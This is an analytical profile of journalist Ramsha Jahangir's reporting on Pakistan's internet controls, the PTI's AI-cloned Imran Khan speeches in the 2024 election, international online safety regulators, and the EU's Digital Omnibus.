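# Ramsha Jahangir on global AI governance from Global Majority perspectives

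## Jahangir's career and body of work

Ramsha Jahangir is a Pakistani journalist and editor who covers technology and human rights. They are deputy editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology, policy and democracy. They previously reported for Dawn, Pakistan's leading English-language newspaper, and led policy and communications at the Global Network Initiative (GNI), where technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors work together on free expression and privacy.

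Jahangir's work is part of a wider argument about AI governance, the laws, standards and international agreements that decide how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Most of humanity lives in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, but a few governments and companies, chiefly in the United States, Europe and China, write most of the rules. Jahangir came to that argument through internet censorship in Pakistan, and in 2025 they wrote mostly about the European Union. Only a minority of their pieces are mainly about AI.

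### Career

Dawn's author page lists seven stories by Jahangir, published between September 2020 and August 2024. All are about Pakistan, and their subjects include the mass-reporting of government critics on social media and the state's web management system. First Draft's *Ramsha Jahangir*, a short profile from Jahangir's time at Dawn, describes Jahangir as a specialist in technology, data and human rights.

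Jahangir then took a master's degree in Journalism, Media and Globalisation at the University of Amsterdam, on a scholarship from the EU's Erasmus Mundus programme. It was a joint degree with Aarhus University in Denmark, according to *Ramsha Jahangir*, a staff-directory entry on The Org. The same entry lists their duties at GNI as organising the work of its Policy Committee and running its internal and external communications. CPDP, an annual Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, lists them as a senior policy and communications associate at GNI.

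In 2024 Jahangir led policy and communications at GNI, published in Dawn, and held one of seven part-time fellowships at Tech Policy Press. Reset, an initiative on technology and democracy, supported the fellowships financially, according to Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2024*.

*Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows* (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025) announced Jahangir's move to full-time editing, as associate editor, on 17 January 2025. Jahangir kept a link to GNI, occasionally representing it as a senior fellow. Tech Policy Press still used the title of associate editor in November 2025 but had changed it to senior editor by 15 February 2026. *Tech Policy Press Welcomes New Assistant Editor, Tech Reporting Fellow* (Hendrix, 2026) also used that title on 1 March. Jahangir had been promoted to deputy editor by 26 August, when *Solana Larsen Named Managing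 Editor of Tech Policy Press* (Hendrix, 2026) used the new title. The publication's staff list still gave Jahangir's title as deputy editor at the end of November 2026.

### Tech Policy Press and the Global Network Initiative

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press, which grew out of an earlier venture called Protego Press. The founders paid for its start with the help of small donations from individuals, and foundations now provide much of its support. Tech Policy Press' *About Us* page lists its donors by year. Reset.tech gave grants in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations gave in both 2024 and 2025, as did DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. The page also lists the Omidyar Network and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but none of the largest platform companies.

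Tech Policy Press says its purpose is to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and it lists the concentration of power first among its concerns. Its choice of subjects is therefore likely to lean towards the harms that technology companies and governments can do. It states that donors have no influence on editorial decisions, and acknowledges that it sometimes publishes people from organisations that share its funders. It has more than 2,000 contributors, according to CPDP's *Ramsha Jahangir* page, and it treats the opinions in their articles as their own. An argument published there is therefore not evidence of what Jahangir thinks, even if Jahangir edited the article.

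GNI is a multistakeholder body of companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped found it in 2008, and Facebook, now Meta, joined in 2013. Member companies pay fees, commit to principles on free expression and privacy, and undergo periodic independent assessments of how they handle government demands to remove content or hand over user data.

From January 2025, Jahangir edited and reported for Tech Policy Press while occasionally speaking for GNI, which takes positions on laws the publication covers. At GNI they had supported advocacy on risk assessment and on human rights due diligence, a company's checks on whether its products damage people's rights. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess such risks and undergo independent audits. Jahangir wrote about those audits in 2024, while on GNI's staff. In early 2025, by then a GNI senior fellow,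 they hosted a Tech Policy Press roundtable on the first risk and audit reports. GNI has also worked on the AI summits, the intergovernmental meetings on AI that began in 2023.

It is hard to say which way such a tie would bias Jahangir's work. GNI's members include both companies that European regulators supervise and civil society groups that want those regulators to be tougher. Any bias would more probably favor GNI's own methods, such as outside assessment and consultation with affected groups, than the companies. Jahangir's reporting gives little sign of sympathy for them. In November 2025 they faulted the European Democracy Shield, a plan against disinformation and foreign interference, for relying on coordination with technology firms at the expense of enforcement.

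Tech Policy Press disclosed the fellowship in its January 2025 announcement. Its current biography, *Ramsha Jahangir*, mentions GNI only as a former employer, which suggests that the fellowship has ended. The Org still lists Jahangir as a senior fellow, though such directories often go out of date. The connection is documented for Jahangir's 2025 articles and interviews, and it matters most in those about risk assessment, audits or civil society's role in making rules.

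### "Global Majority" and "Global South"

"Global Majority" means the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, who make up roughly 85 per cent of the world's population. The British educator Rosemary Campbell-Stephens popularised the term through work on school leadership in London in the early 2000s, as a substitute for "ethnic minority", which obscures the fact that these groups are most of the world's population. Used this way, the term also covers people of African or Asian descent in Europe or North America, but writers on technology policy more often apply it to countries. Jahangir was the guest on the Centre for Communication Governance's *Changing Landscapes* (2025), a podcast from a law university in Delhi whose announced subjects include "Global Majority countries".

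"Global South" is the older term, and it groups countries by wealth and political position. An international commission under Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, popularised the division in 1980 with a line across the map that put Australia and New Zealand in the North. The two terms overlap heavily but not completely. A count by continent includes Japan's people in the Global Majority because Japan is in Asia, but hardly anyone would put Japan in the Global South. A British citizen of Pakistani descent belongs to the Global Majority, as Campbell-Stephens uses the term, but lives in the North.

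Critics of "Global South" point out that Pakistan, India and China all lie north of the equator, and that the term defines very different societies by what they lack compared with rich ones. "Global Majority" avoids the second problem but has others. A large population is not a measure of power, and while China and India have big technology industries and governments that can shape international rules, most small African or Caribbean states cannot shape them. The term can also hide conflict within a country. A Pakistani journalist and the Pakistani official who blocks a website both belong to the Global Majority, but they want opposite things from internet regulation. This objection especially applies to Jahangir's work, because much of their reporting from Pakistan concerns disputes between the state and its citizens. Giving Pakistan's government a seat at an international meeting would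 not resolve those citizens' complaints.

### Three laws

Three laws recur in this work, one Pakistani and two European.

Pakistan's parliament passed the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), the country's cybercrime law, in 2016. The act is also the legal basis for much of Pakistan's blocking of online content. Himal Southasian's *The disconnect on Digital Pakistan* (2020) recounts that by 2020 the regulator was using it against whole apps. Later amendments introduced the idea of "fake news", and in February 2026 an Islamabad High Court judge asked how anyone was to determine what that meant, according to Tahaffuz's *News Alerts*.

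The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, in full effect since February 2024. Platforms must explain their decisions to remove content or suspend accounts, and users can challenge those decisions before certified bodies outside the courts. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest obligations, including independent audits and yearly assessments of the risks they pose to society.

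The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for sensitive ones such as hiring, and has separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Commission presented it as the first legal framework on AI anywhere (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025, *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*). National governments are still filling in parts of it, including through an Italian decree on liability in September 2026 (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

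### The make-up of the work

Thirty-one items by or with Jahangir appear across Dawn's author page, the 2024 fellowship page, Jahangir's Bluesky feed for late 2025, the Tech Policy Press podcast listings and the pages of other podcasts.

| Kind of work | European Union | Pakistan and India | Several regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for Dawn, 2020–2024 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Articles as a Tech Policy Press fellow, 2024 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
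| Articles for Tech Policy Press on the late-2025 feed | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Podcast episodes as host, early 2025 to February 2026 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Podcast appearances as guest, 2020–2025 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 4 | 31 |

The lists are incomplete. For example, they all omit investigations by Jahangir that Coda Story published. They still show a clear shift in focus from Pakistan to the European Union. Every listed Dawn story is about Pakistan. In the fellowship year, three articles were about the DSA, one was about Pakistan, and two were about efforts by regulators in different countries to align their online safety rules. Of the fourteen articles and hosted episodes from 2025, twelve are about the European Union.

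That last figure probably overstates the tilt toward Europe. The six articles come from a feed covering late October to mid-December 2025, when the Commission fined the social network X under the DSA and proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU rules on data, privacy and AI. Any technology reporter interested in Brussels would have written mostly about these events. The podcast is a steadier measure because its episodes are spread over the year, and six of the eight were about Europe.

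Nine of the sixteen European items cover the DSA and its enforcement, from the "trusted flaggers" whose reports of illegal content must get priority from platforms to the fine against X. Another five cover AI, including the AI Act's timetable, the voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, and whether the DSA should apply to ChatGPT. The other two cover the Commission's drive to simplify its technology rules and the Democracy Shield. None of the thirty-one articles and episodes is devoted to Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, which is a large gap for a body of work that bears on the Global Majority. Jahangir's direct evidence comes from Pakistan, and their coverage of other regions comes mostly through the effects of European law or the people they interview.

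Some kinds of work are also better evidence of Jahangir's views than others. Jahangir wrote the articles, which range from news reports to explanatory pieces on what a regulator might do next. As a podcast guest, Jahangir speaks for themselves and more freely. Hendrix interviewed them about Pakistan's election in *Pakistan and the Intersection of Tech & Elections* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2024), and the Delhi podcast of July 2025 covered Europe, the Trump administration and the outlook of Global Majority countries.

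As a host, Jahangir mostly asks questions. In the May 2025 Tech Policy Press episode on the conflict between India and Pakistan, the judgements about platforms and disinformation come from the two guests, the Indian fact-checker Pratik Sinha and Asad Baig, founder of the Pakistani group Media Matters for Democracy. The closest thing to a programme about the wider world was Tech Policy Press' March 2025 panel *Technology, Democracy, and Power* (2025). For it, Jahangir brought together journalists from Rest of World, Coda Story and Euractiv with the investigative reporter Anisha Dutta. One of the panel's questions was what reporters could learn from covering technology and politics in non-Western countries. That choice of question gives some indication of Jahangir's interests, but the answers came from the panellists.

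Jahangir is credited by name less often for editing and commissioning. After Tech Policy Press published Fabio Votta's article on Meta and Google's withdrawal of political advertising in the EU, Jahangir was thanked in a Bluesky post for giving its writer the space. The publication also ran investigations with the research group AlgorithmWatch into data centres in Ireland and Germany, and in March 2026 Jahangir spoke on its behalf about a new reporting fellowship in the United Kingdom, run jointly with openDemocracy. This work, too, focuses largely on Europe.

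Jahangir's social media posts are blunter than their headlines. In November 2025 they wrote on Bluesky that Europe kept "chanting that deregulation will spark innovation" and had nothing to show for it. A day later, introducing an article by Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, they called the Commission's simplification plan, the Digital Omnibus, "a sweeping rollback of core digital rights". Jahangir has publicly taken a side on the Omnibus, at least, and reports on it as a critic.

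## Internet control and AI in Pakistan's elections

### Party politics on Twitter

Pakistan's parliament voted Imran Khan out as prime minister in April 2022. Within days, supporters of his party, the Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), were spreading the slogan "Imported Hukoomat Namanzur" (imported government unacceptable) on Twitter. Jahangir covered the campaign for Dawn. The slogan's hashtag generated 17 million tweets, including retweets, according to Dawn's *The curious case of anti-state smear campaigns on Twitter*, published on 14 April. Two hashtags attacking the army drew about 69,000 and 410,000 tweets. Pakistan had 3.4 million Twitter accounts at the time.

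The Federal Investigation Agency was pursuing activists over the anti-army posts, so it mattered who had organised the posts. Asad Baig of Media Matters for Democracy told Dawn that 30 per cent of the accounts using one anti-army hashtag, and 45 per cent of those using another, had also posted the PTI's slogan. Baig also found that 72 per cent of the anti-army traffic came from inside Pakistan, which counted against the theory of a foreign campaign. The PTI denied any part in it. The overlap does not show whether the party was involved, because a slogan with 17 million tweets had probably reached most politically active users, and many accounts would have posted under both hashtags even if the party had directed nobody.

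A week later, The Friday Times' *Organic or inorganic* (2022) quoted Jahangir calling the PTI's trend "a mix of organic and inorganic activity". Some accounts had tweeted, retweeted or liked posts under the hashtag more than 1,000 times, and the number of large accounts posting it together suggested coordination. But Jahangir thought the total was too high for coordination alone to explain. The new government's supporters blamed bots, and Digital Rights Monitor reported that Marriyum Aurangzeb, a leader of the PML-N party, claimed 532 of the accounts involved were fake. Those accounts would have had to tweet more than 30,000 times each to produce 17 million tweets, so Jahangir's explanation fits the numbers better.

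On 20 April Khan answered supporters' questions for over an hour on Spaces, Twitter's live audio feature. More than 446,000 users took part, with an average of 165,000 listening at a time, according to Dawn's *Former PM Imran hosts record-breaking ‘Twitter rally’* (2022). Gulf News' *Pakistan’s ex-PM Khan holds ‘record-breaking’ Twitter Spaces session* gives 165,000 as the number reached "at one point" rather than as an average. Jahangir said in 2024 that Twitter had not officially confirmed that the session set a record. Khan told listeners that the mainstream media were blacking out his party, but that social media would get information out anyway.

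### The interception system

Jahangir (2024), in *Pakistan On Verge of Techno-Authoritarian Turn*, published in Tech Policy Press on 10 July 2024, argued that Pakistan no longer hid its censorship. The article is openly critical of the government. It first discusses the Lawful Intercept Management System, which gives the armed forces and the main intelligence agency, the Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), access to telephone and internet traffic.

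The telecom regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, requires phone companies to install the system on their networks. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes how an agent can enter a phone number to obtain that phone's location, calls and text messages. The agent can also read any unencrypted web page the user visits, but if the site is encrypted, the agent sees only which site it was. Jahangir says the system also collects encrypted messages from apps such as WhatsApp but cannot read them, so the authorities would have to ask the company for the content. Amnesty International traced most of the technology to the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion.

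The public learned of the system through a lawsuit. Someone had recorded private calls, including those of Khan and his wife, Bushra Bibi, and leaked them on social media. Bushra Bibi and the son of a former chief justice sued in the Islamabad High Court. When Justice Babar Sattar asked what law allowed the recording of calls, the government's lawyer answered that it was "being done under a legal framework", the Daily Times reported. Sattar concluded that, on first examination, no official had authority to carry out such surveillance, according to Dawn.

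Jahangir's article relies mainly on two of the court's findings. The first is a "rough estimation" that the state can monitor more than 4 million citizens at any given time. Phone companies had to give the agencies access to the data of 2 per cent of their users, about 4 million people, according to Global Voices' *Pakistan's intelligence agencies gain legal cover for surveillance* (2024). The figure measures capacity, not how many people the ISI has actually monitored, and Jahangir's heading, "Keeping tabs on millions", blurs the difference. The second finding is that no agency had ever sought a warrant under the Investigation for Fair Trial Act of 2013, the law that is supposed to govern surveillance. This is more damaging because it shows that the legal safeguard had never operated, however many people the agencies were watching.

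On 8 July 2024 the government then gave the ISI a legal basis to intercept calls and messages in the interest of national security, by issuing a notification under the telecommunications act of 1996. The order sheet in the Islamabad High Court's *Shafqat Mehmood Chauhan, etc. Vs Federation of Pakistan, etc* (2024) records that the court took up two lawyers' petition against the notification on 12 July. Dawn reported that the Supreme Court soon stopped the High Court from proceeding with the leaks case and declared that the High Court's orders of 29 May and 25 June exceeded its authority. That lifted the restrictions Sattar had placed on surveillance. But the ruling concerned the High Court's authority, so it is not evidence that the agencies had ever asked for a warrant.

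### The block on X and the government's case

The article's other main subject is the blocking of X, formerly Twitter. *Pakistan blocked Twitter/X* (Yachmeneva and Xynou, 2025) uses network tests by the Open Observatory of Network Interference to date the start of the block to 17 February 2024, nine days after the general election. The government gave no explanation at first, but eventually defended the block in a written reply to the Sindh High Court, which was hearing several petitions challenging it.

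The Interior Ministry told the court that X was a "threat to peace and national security" because it spread misinformation and incited violence. It also said X had not complied with the Removal and Blocking of Unlawful Online Content Rules of 2020, which the government had issued under PECA, the cybercrime law. The ministry denied that the block violated the constitution's protection of free expression. It cited the precedent of TikTok, which the government had blocked and then restored once the company signed an agreement to follow Pakistani law.

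Jahangir had already written about the 2020 rules. Dawn lists two of Jahangir's articles, from December 2020 and February 2021, on objections by the Asia Internet Coalition, a trade group of technology companies. The coalition complained that the rules forced companies to open local offices and made it hard for them to offer services in Pakistan.

The compliance argument deserves some weight, since a state can reasonably expect a foreign company to obey its laws, and the European Union also fines platforms that do not. The telecom regulator's chairman told senators that X had the worst record of any platform and had acted on just 7 per cent of recent complaints, according to The Standard's *PTA Ready to End Ban on X if Government Issues Orders*. But that figure does not show how many complaints were about incitement and how many were about criticism of the government. Jahangir points out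 that the authorities expected companies to prohibit content that offends "religious, cultural, or ethnic sensitivities", a category with no clear limits. A company could reasonably reject most requests made under such a standard.

Officials also argued that Pakistan was only following a worldwide trend. In August 2024, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, the minister of state for IT, called the upgrade of the country's web filtering system "a routine exercise" across the globe and a legitimate defence against cyberattacks. Dawn noted that she named no other country that had such a system.

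Jahangir replies that Pakistan differs from many other countries because its restrictions lack transparency, a clear and consistent legal basis, and independent oversight. The evidence on transparency is strong, since Jahangir describes months of "denial, confusion and obfuscation" before the government confirmed that the ban on X would stay. Jahangir also notes that a court had already found the 2020 rules, on first examination, to violate the constitution. The regulator's lack of independence was clear when its chairman told the same senators that the ban would end "on the day the government asks us to".

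The comparison with other countries is less detailed. Jahangir writes that democracies often rely on transparency, judicial review and cooperation with platforms, but names no countries. A co-founder of the Pakistani digital rights group Bolo Bhi made the case more carefully the following month in Dawn's *Digital check-post* (2024). The co-founder concedes that large democracies have also justified surveillance in the name of national security, but argues that courts, legislators and critics in those countries have forced reforms.

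### X, the firewall and PECA since 2024

Pakistan restored access to X on 7 May 2025, during the four-day conflict with India, as the regulator's chairman confirmed in Dawn's *PTA restores X access across Pakistan* (2025). Senator Palwasha Khan, whose party supports the government, said that Pakistan had to respond to India in a "narrative war", according to Nukta's *X restored in Pakistan to counter India in ‘narrative war’, says lawmaker*. This fits badly with the Interior Ministry's argument in court that misinformation on X threatened national security, since an armed conflict would be expected to increase that threat. Freedom House's 2025 assessment, *Pakistan*, found that X carried a great deal of misinformation about the conflict, some of it from accounts linked to Pakistan's own government. The timing supports the view that political usefulness mattered more to the government than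 its stated reasons.

The web filtering system, which Pakistanis call the firewall, is still in place. Its first version dates from 2018 and used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. Amnesty International found that a new version, built around products from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, replaced it in 2023. The firewall can block websites and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks. It also inspects data packets passing through the network and can read the unencrypted ones. In August 2024, Jahangir reported in Dawn that industry sources had hinted that the authorities were installing controls at the country's two largest content delivery networks. These are groups of servers that keep copies of popular content close to users, so controls there could affect many services at once.

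Businesses blamed the firewall for slow connections, and the software industry's association put the possible losses at $300 million. Dawn's *Pakistan's Internet Recession* cites a much higher estimate from the review site Top10VPN of $1.62 billion for all of Pakistan's shutdowns in 2024, which lasted 9,735 hours in total. That is more than the 8,784 hours in the year, so the total must count some simultaneous disruptions separately. The block on X lasted more than 7,600 hours of 2024 and probably accounts for most of the total. In February 2026, after press reports that the government was rolling the firewall back, the IT ministry's top official told a parliamentary committee that it was fully functional, according to Dawn's *Firewall confusion* (2026).

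Freedom House recounts that officials threatened to block unregistered VPNs in November 2024 but dropped the plan, reportedly because the Law Ministry found that they had no legal power to do it. In January 2025 parliament widened the state's powers by amending PECA. Previously only the injured person could bring a complaint under the act. Now the state can too, and *Firewall confusion* describes frequent state complaints against journalists, lawyers and academics.

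The amendment also created a Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority, which can order platforms to remove material within 24 to 48 hours, fine them up to 500 million rupees and recommend blocking those that repeatedly disobey. The government appointed its first chairman in March 2026, but in July the authority still had no budget, office or staff, according to *Pakistan's New Social Media Regulator Still Has No Budget or Office* (Nasir, 2026). In October the Interior Ministry, which had defended the block on X in court, appointed a lawyer and former Punjab minister as chairman for five years, as *Azfar Ali Nasir appointed chairman of Pakistan’s social media regulatory authority* (Mahmood, 2026) reported. By late November the government planned to require large platforms, streaming services and prominent online creators to register with the authority, according to Journalism Pakistan's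 *Social media registration plan raises journalism concerns*.

In July 2024, Jahangir could argue that much of the state's control had no clear legal basis. That objection is somewhat weaker now that Pakistan has put more of this control into law. Jahangir's objection about independent oversight is as strong as before, because the new authority's chairman owes the post to a ministry. Freedom House gives Pakistan 0 out of 4 for the independence of its internet regulators and 27 out of 100 for internet freedom overall.

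### Khan's cloned voice

The general election of 8 February 2024 took place under many of these controls. Social media platforms had gone down during the PTI's online rallies once in December 2023 and twice in January 2024, according to Arab News' *Pakistan’s disconnected election*. On election day the authorities cut mobile internet access. Dawn reported that the monitoring group NetBlocks called the blackout one of the largest it had observed in any country. Khan was in prison and the PTI could not run under its own name, so its candidates had to stand as independents. They still became the largest bloc in parliament. In an Al Jazeera article on the disruptions later that month, Jahangir called the Pakistani internet "a battleground" of slowed connections and targeted shutdowns.

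On the day it appeared, Jahangir discussed the election with Justin Hendrix on the Tech Policy Press podcast. As Hendrix and Jahangir recount, the PTI used ElevenLabs software to clone Khan's voice and released speeches in that voice before and after the vote. Global Voices' *Pakistan's general elections* (2024) includes a screenshot of one, a victory speech that Khan's YouTube channel carried as an "AI version". The party said that Khan had written the words in prison or passed them on through lawyers. Its videos prominently stated that the audio was synthetic, and Jahangir praised the party as "very responsible" for this.

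The PTI also set up a chatbot on Khan's official Facebook page. Voters could ask it where to vote and, after the election, how many votes each candidate had received at their polling station. Jahangir did not say whether it used generative AI, and a simple lookup program could have answered these questions. Other parties told Jahangir that they had used ChatGPT to write social media posts and other campaign material because they had little money. Jahangir said Pakistani parties spend less on social media advertising than Indian ones, and most lack the PTI's network of skilled volunteers abroad.

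Hendrix asked whether this was a counter-narrative to the usual fears about AI in elections. Jahangir instead called it "a different perspective". They saw the cloned voice as a way around censorship, and AI more generally as a cheap tool for parties with few resources, provided the parties used it responsibly. They also acknowledged that deepfakes of Khan had circulated during the campaign.

The digital rights writer Shmyla Khan (2024) was less impressed, writing in *Digital election campaigns* in January 2024 that no mainstream party seemed to have a forward-looking approach to the responsible use of technology. Both judgements can be true, because a party can label its own videos properly and still have no rules for its volunteers or for responding when someone else fakes its leader.

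### Verification and labels

Hendrix also asked whether the party was delivering words that Khan had approved or was "puppeting" him. Jahangir could only report what the PTI said, and no neutral observer could check it. Khan and the lawyers know the truth, but the lawyers work for Khan, and the party had strong reason to say the words were genuine. Prison officials might know something about the messages that went in and out, but they answer to a state that was trying to keep Khan quiet.

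Listeners can learn from a label that a machine produced the sound, but not whether Khan chose the words. Politicians routinely deliver speeches that other people wrote, and people don't consider this deceptive because the politician reads the text aloud and takes responsibility for it. A prisoner with a cloned voice cannot do that in public. The closest substitute would be for a lawyer to publish the full text with a signed statement that Khan had approved it. Listeners would still have to trust the lawyer, but a named person would be accountable if the statement were false.

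Khan could also have disowned a false speech later, through visitors or in court. Inventing one would therefore have been risky for the PTI, which is a reason to believe its account of the main speeches. That risk would have done much less to deter small changes of wording or emphasis, which Khan might never have heard about in prison.

Labels can also be lost when people copy and share a video. A text notice disappears if someone extracts the sound and forwards it as a voice message, and a spoken notice at the start disappears if someone cuts out a later clip. Jahangir described the labels on the party's own videos but gave no evidence about what happened to copies, so the praise for the PTI applies only to the videos as the party released them. Jahangir also said that many Pakistanis have little experience with digital technology, which makes losing a label more serious.

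Deepfakes make the problem worse because voters who are used to hearing a synthetic Khan with the party's approval can no longer treat an artificial-sounding voice as a sign that a message is false. They could look for the message on the party's official channels, but the authorities had blocked the PTI's website, and platforms had gone down during its rallies. This censorship gave the party a good reason to clone Khan's voice, but it also made it harder for voters to tell the approved clone from a forgery. The chatbot's answers are easier to check, since a voter can compare a polling station address with the official list.

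### AI in other elections of 2024

Pakistan's election was one of many that year in which campaigns used generative AI. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines data from two projects that tracked such cases around the world. It records where each use took place, who was behind it, which platforms it spread on and in what form. It sorts the uses into seven types: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing.

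The study supports Jahangir's view that AI in elections is not only a source of disinformation. Three of its seven types need not involve deception, and one of them, dissenting, is close to what Jahangir saw in Khan's speeches. Gulbrandsen and colleagues also ask whether the communicator in each use is authentic and, separately, whether the content is correct. It is hard to say whether the communicator in Khan's speeches was authentic, because the voice was artificial but, if the PTI's account is true, Khan was still the speaker.

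The study covers only cases that came to public attention, so it cannot show how common each type of use was. A fake recording of a famous politician is likely to make the news, but a small party that drafts its posts with ChatGPT usually leaves no trace that a tracking project could find. Jahangir learned about the drafting by asking the parties. Their account has no numbers either, but it suggests that collections of public cases miss much of parties' ordinary campaign work with AI.

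## European technology rules and their effect on other countries

Pakistani officials defended their internet controls by saying that other countries had similar ones. In 2024 Jahangir wrote two articles on how such rules spread and on the regulators who want to align their countries' online safety laws. In 2025 Jahangir covered the European Union as it began to loosen some of the laws other countries had used as models.

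### The regulators' network

The Global Online Safety Regulators Network began in November 2022 with four members and had seven by March 2024. Jahangir's *Amid Flurry of Online Safety Laws, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network* (2024) lists the seven as the regulators of Australia, Fiji, France, Ireland, South Africa, South Korea and the United Kingdom. None were from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Ofcom, the UK regulator and then the network's chair, told Jahangir that its key goal for the year was a more diverse membership. By November 2025 the network had nine members, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Niamh Hodnett appointed Chair of Global Online Safety Regulators Network* (2025). The two new members were from Slovakia and the Netherlands, which raised Europe's share from three of seven to five of nine.

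The entry criteria probably explain part of the gap. Members must have legal powers over online safety and meet a test of political independence, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *The Global Online Safety Regulators Network*. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, told Jahangir that the criteria also included human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Pakistan's new social media authority would struggle to qualify because it lacks political independence. That is a good reason to exclude it, but it leaves Pakistani users with no regulator to represent them in the network.

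Members of the Global Online Safety Regulators Network want to act together because platforms are richer and larger than any one regulator. In their *GOSRN Position Statement on Regulatory Coherence* (2024), they write that coordination lets them "exercise collective influence". Jahangir's *From Local Laws to Global Standards?* (2024) describes their proposals. Countries could keep different laws but use similar methods for risk assessments, so that a company would not have to start over for each regulator. Regulators could also share information when the victim, the abuser and the platform are in three different countries, and might one day investigate a platform jointly.

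The same article covers cooperation agreements that the European Commission signed in June 2024 with Ofcom, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and a group of European media regulators. It also reports on a UNESCO meeting in Dubrovnik, where Jahangir was a panelist. UNESCO counted participants from 124 countries in the new forum of regulators, a far wider group than the network. But Jahangir saw a "significant disparity in resources, capacity, and skills" between regulators from the North and those from Global Majority countries, and thought joint enforcement would remain difficult across such different political systems.

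### Copying European law

A country with a small market has good reason to copy Europe's technology rules. Mashilo Boloka of South Africa's Film and Publication Board told Jahangir that platforms respect the laws of the developed world and deal with other countries differently. Nigeria and Ghana had asked Boloka for help shaping online safety laws. A company can ignore an unusual rule in a small country or threaten to leave, but it has a weaker excuse for refusing a duty it already performs in Europe, where it has built the complaints system and paid the auditors. Copying also saves work for regulators who, as Boloka said, lack money and technical support. A legislature that copies the whole Digital Services Act (DSA) gets users' rights to an explanation and an appeal, as well as the platforms' duty to deal with illegal content.

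One argument against copying the DSA is that it mostly leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. In a country that punishes "fake news" or insults to the army, even a faithful copy would give the authorities a faster way to get criticism removed. Two DSA mechanisms that Jahangir has covered separately could also be abused there, and where courts are weak, nobody could reliably correct the abuse. National regulators choose the "trusted flaggers" whose reports platforms must handle first, so a regulator under a ministry's control could choose the government's supporters. The yearly audits depend on auditors being able to criticise a company, and indirectly the state's demands on it, without losing their licences.

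A government can also copy the powers in another country's law and leave out the protections. Jahangir asked the network what it was doing to stop governments from "copy-pasting" laws from the North to justify excessive powers, and cited recent laws in Sri Lanka and Vietnam that give governments more control over online content. Inman Grant replied that the network would be concerned about politically motivated censorship anywhere, and pointed to its membership criteria. But those criteria only determine who may join, so they don't prevent governments outside the network from copying laws in this way.

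Jahangir does not show that either country took its wording from European law. Pakistan's cybercrime law and blocking rules are older than the DSA, so governments don't need a European model to censor, but European law can give them a respectable comparison for their own rules. On balance, the case against copying European rules seems stronger where a ministry controls the regulator, at least for powers to order removals or choose flaggers. Transparency duties are safer to copy, and regulators elsewhere can sometimes benefit from them without any new law. Australia's eSafety Commissioner told Jahangir that it had used data published under the DSA to check whether platforms were following Australian rules.

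### The Digital Omnibus

By April 2025 the Commission had shelved its draft rules on AI liability and begun reviewing its main digital laws. Jahangir asked six experts about the reasons for *What's Behind Europe's Push to "Simplify" Tech Regulation?* (2025). Most accepted that the rules could be complex and burdensome, especially for small firms, but doubted that deregulation would make Europe competitive. Alexandre de Streel of the University of Namur observed that Silicon Valley developed in one of the most regulated American states. Jahangir concluded that fragmented markets, a lack of strategy and scarce risk capital held Europe back more than the number of rules did.

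None of the six experts spoke for a technology company or a trade association, so the article does little to test what businesses say. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament and former Meta lobbyist, voiced the businesses' complaint in the Deccan Herald's *Europe begins rethinking its crackdown on Big Tech*. She described a "jungle" of overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules that slowed product development and drove companies elsewhere. Several of Jahangir's experts also complained of overlap, but they differ from Salla over the remedy, since better coordination between authorities could remove contradictions without removing protections.

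Jahangir (2025), in *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI*, reported on leaked drafts of the Digital Omnibus nine days before the Commission published it. Much of the article concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR applies only to personal data, which the draft defined more narrowly. For example, an advertising ID, a number that singles out a phone without naming its owner, might no longer count as personal data, even if someone could link it to other information. The Austrian privacy group noyb warned that this would allow more tracking.

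The GDPR also requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. The draft accepted AI training as a legitimate interest, with unspecified safeguards, and extended this to some sensitive data. People could still object, but noyb pointed out that they would rarely know a company was using their data. The draft applied similar reasoning to cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's device. Sites now need consent for most cookies, but the draft would have let them set more cookies first and left users to refuse afterwards.

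The Commission was considering a one-year grace period for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act and a delay until August 2027 in penalties for failing to label AI-generated content. Article 6 of the act lets a provider exempt its own system from the high-risk category if it registers the decision in a public database. The draft removed this registration requirement, so outsiders could not challenge exemptions they didn't know about.

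The Commission said the package would cut costs for smaller companies and reduce the number of cookie banners users see. It expected savings of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Lawfare reported that it called the plan "simplification, not deregulation". The Commission had prepared no impact assessments, saying the changes were "targeted and technical". That defence is hard to accept for a new definition of personal data, because the definition determines what the whole law protects. Noyb said some Commission departments had five working days to review a draft of more than 180 pages.

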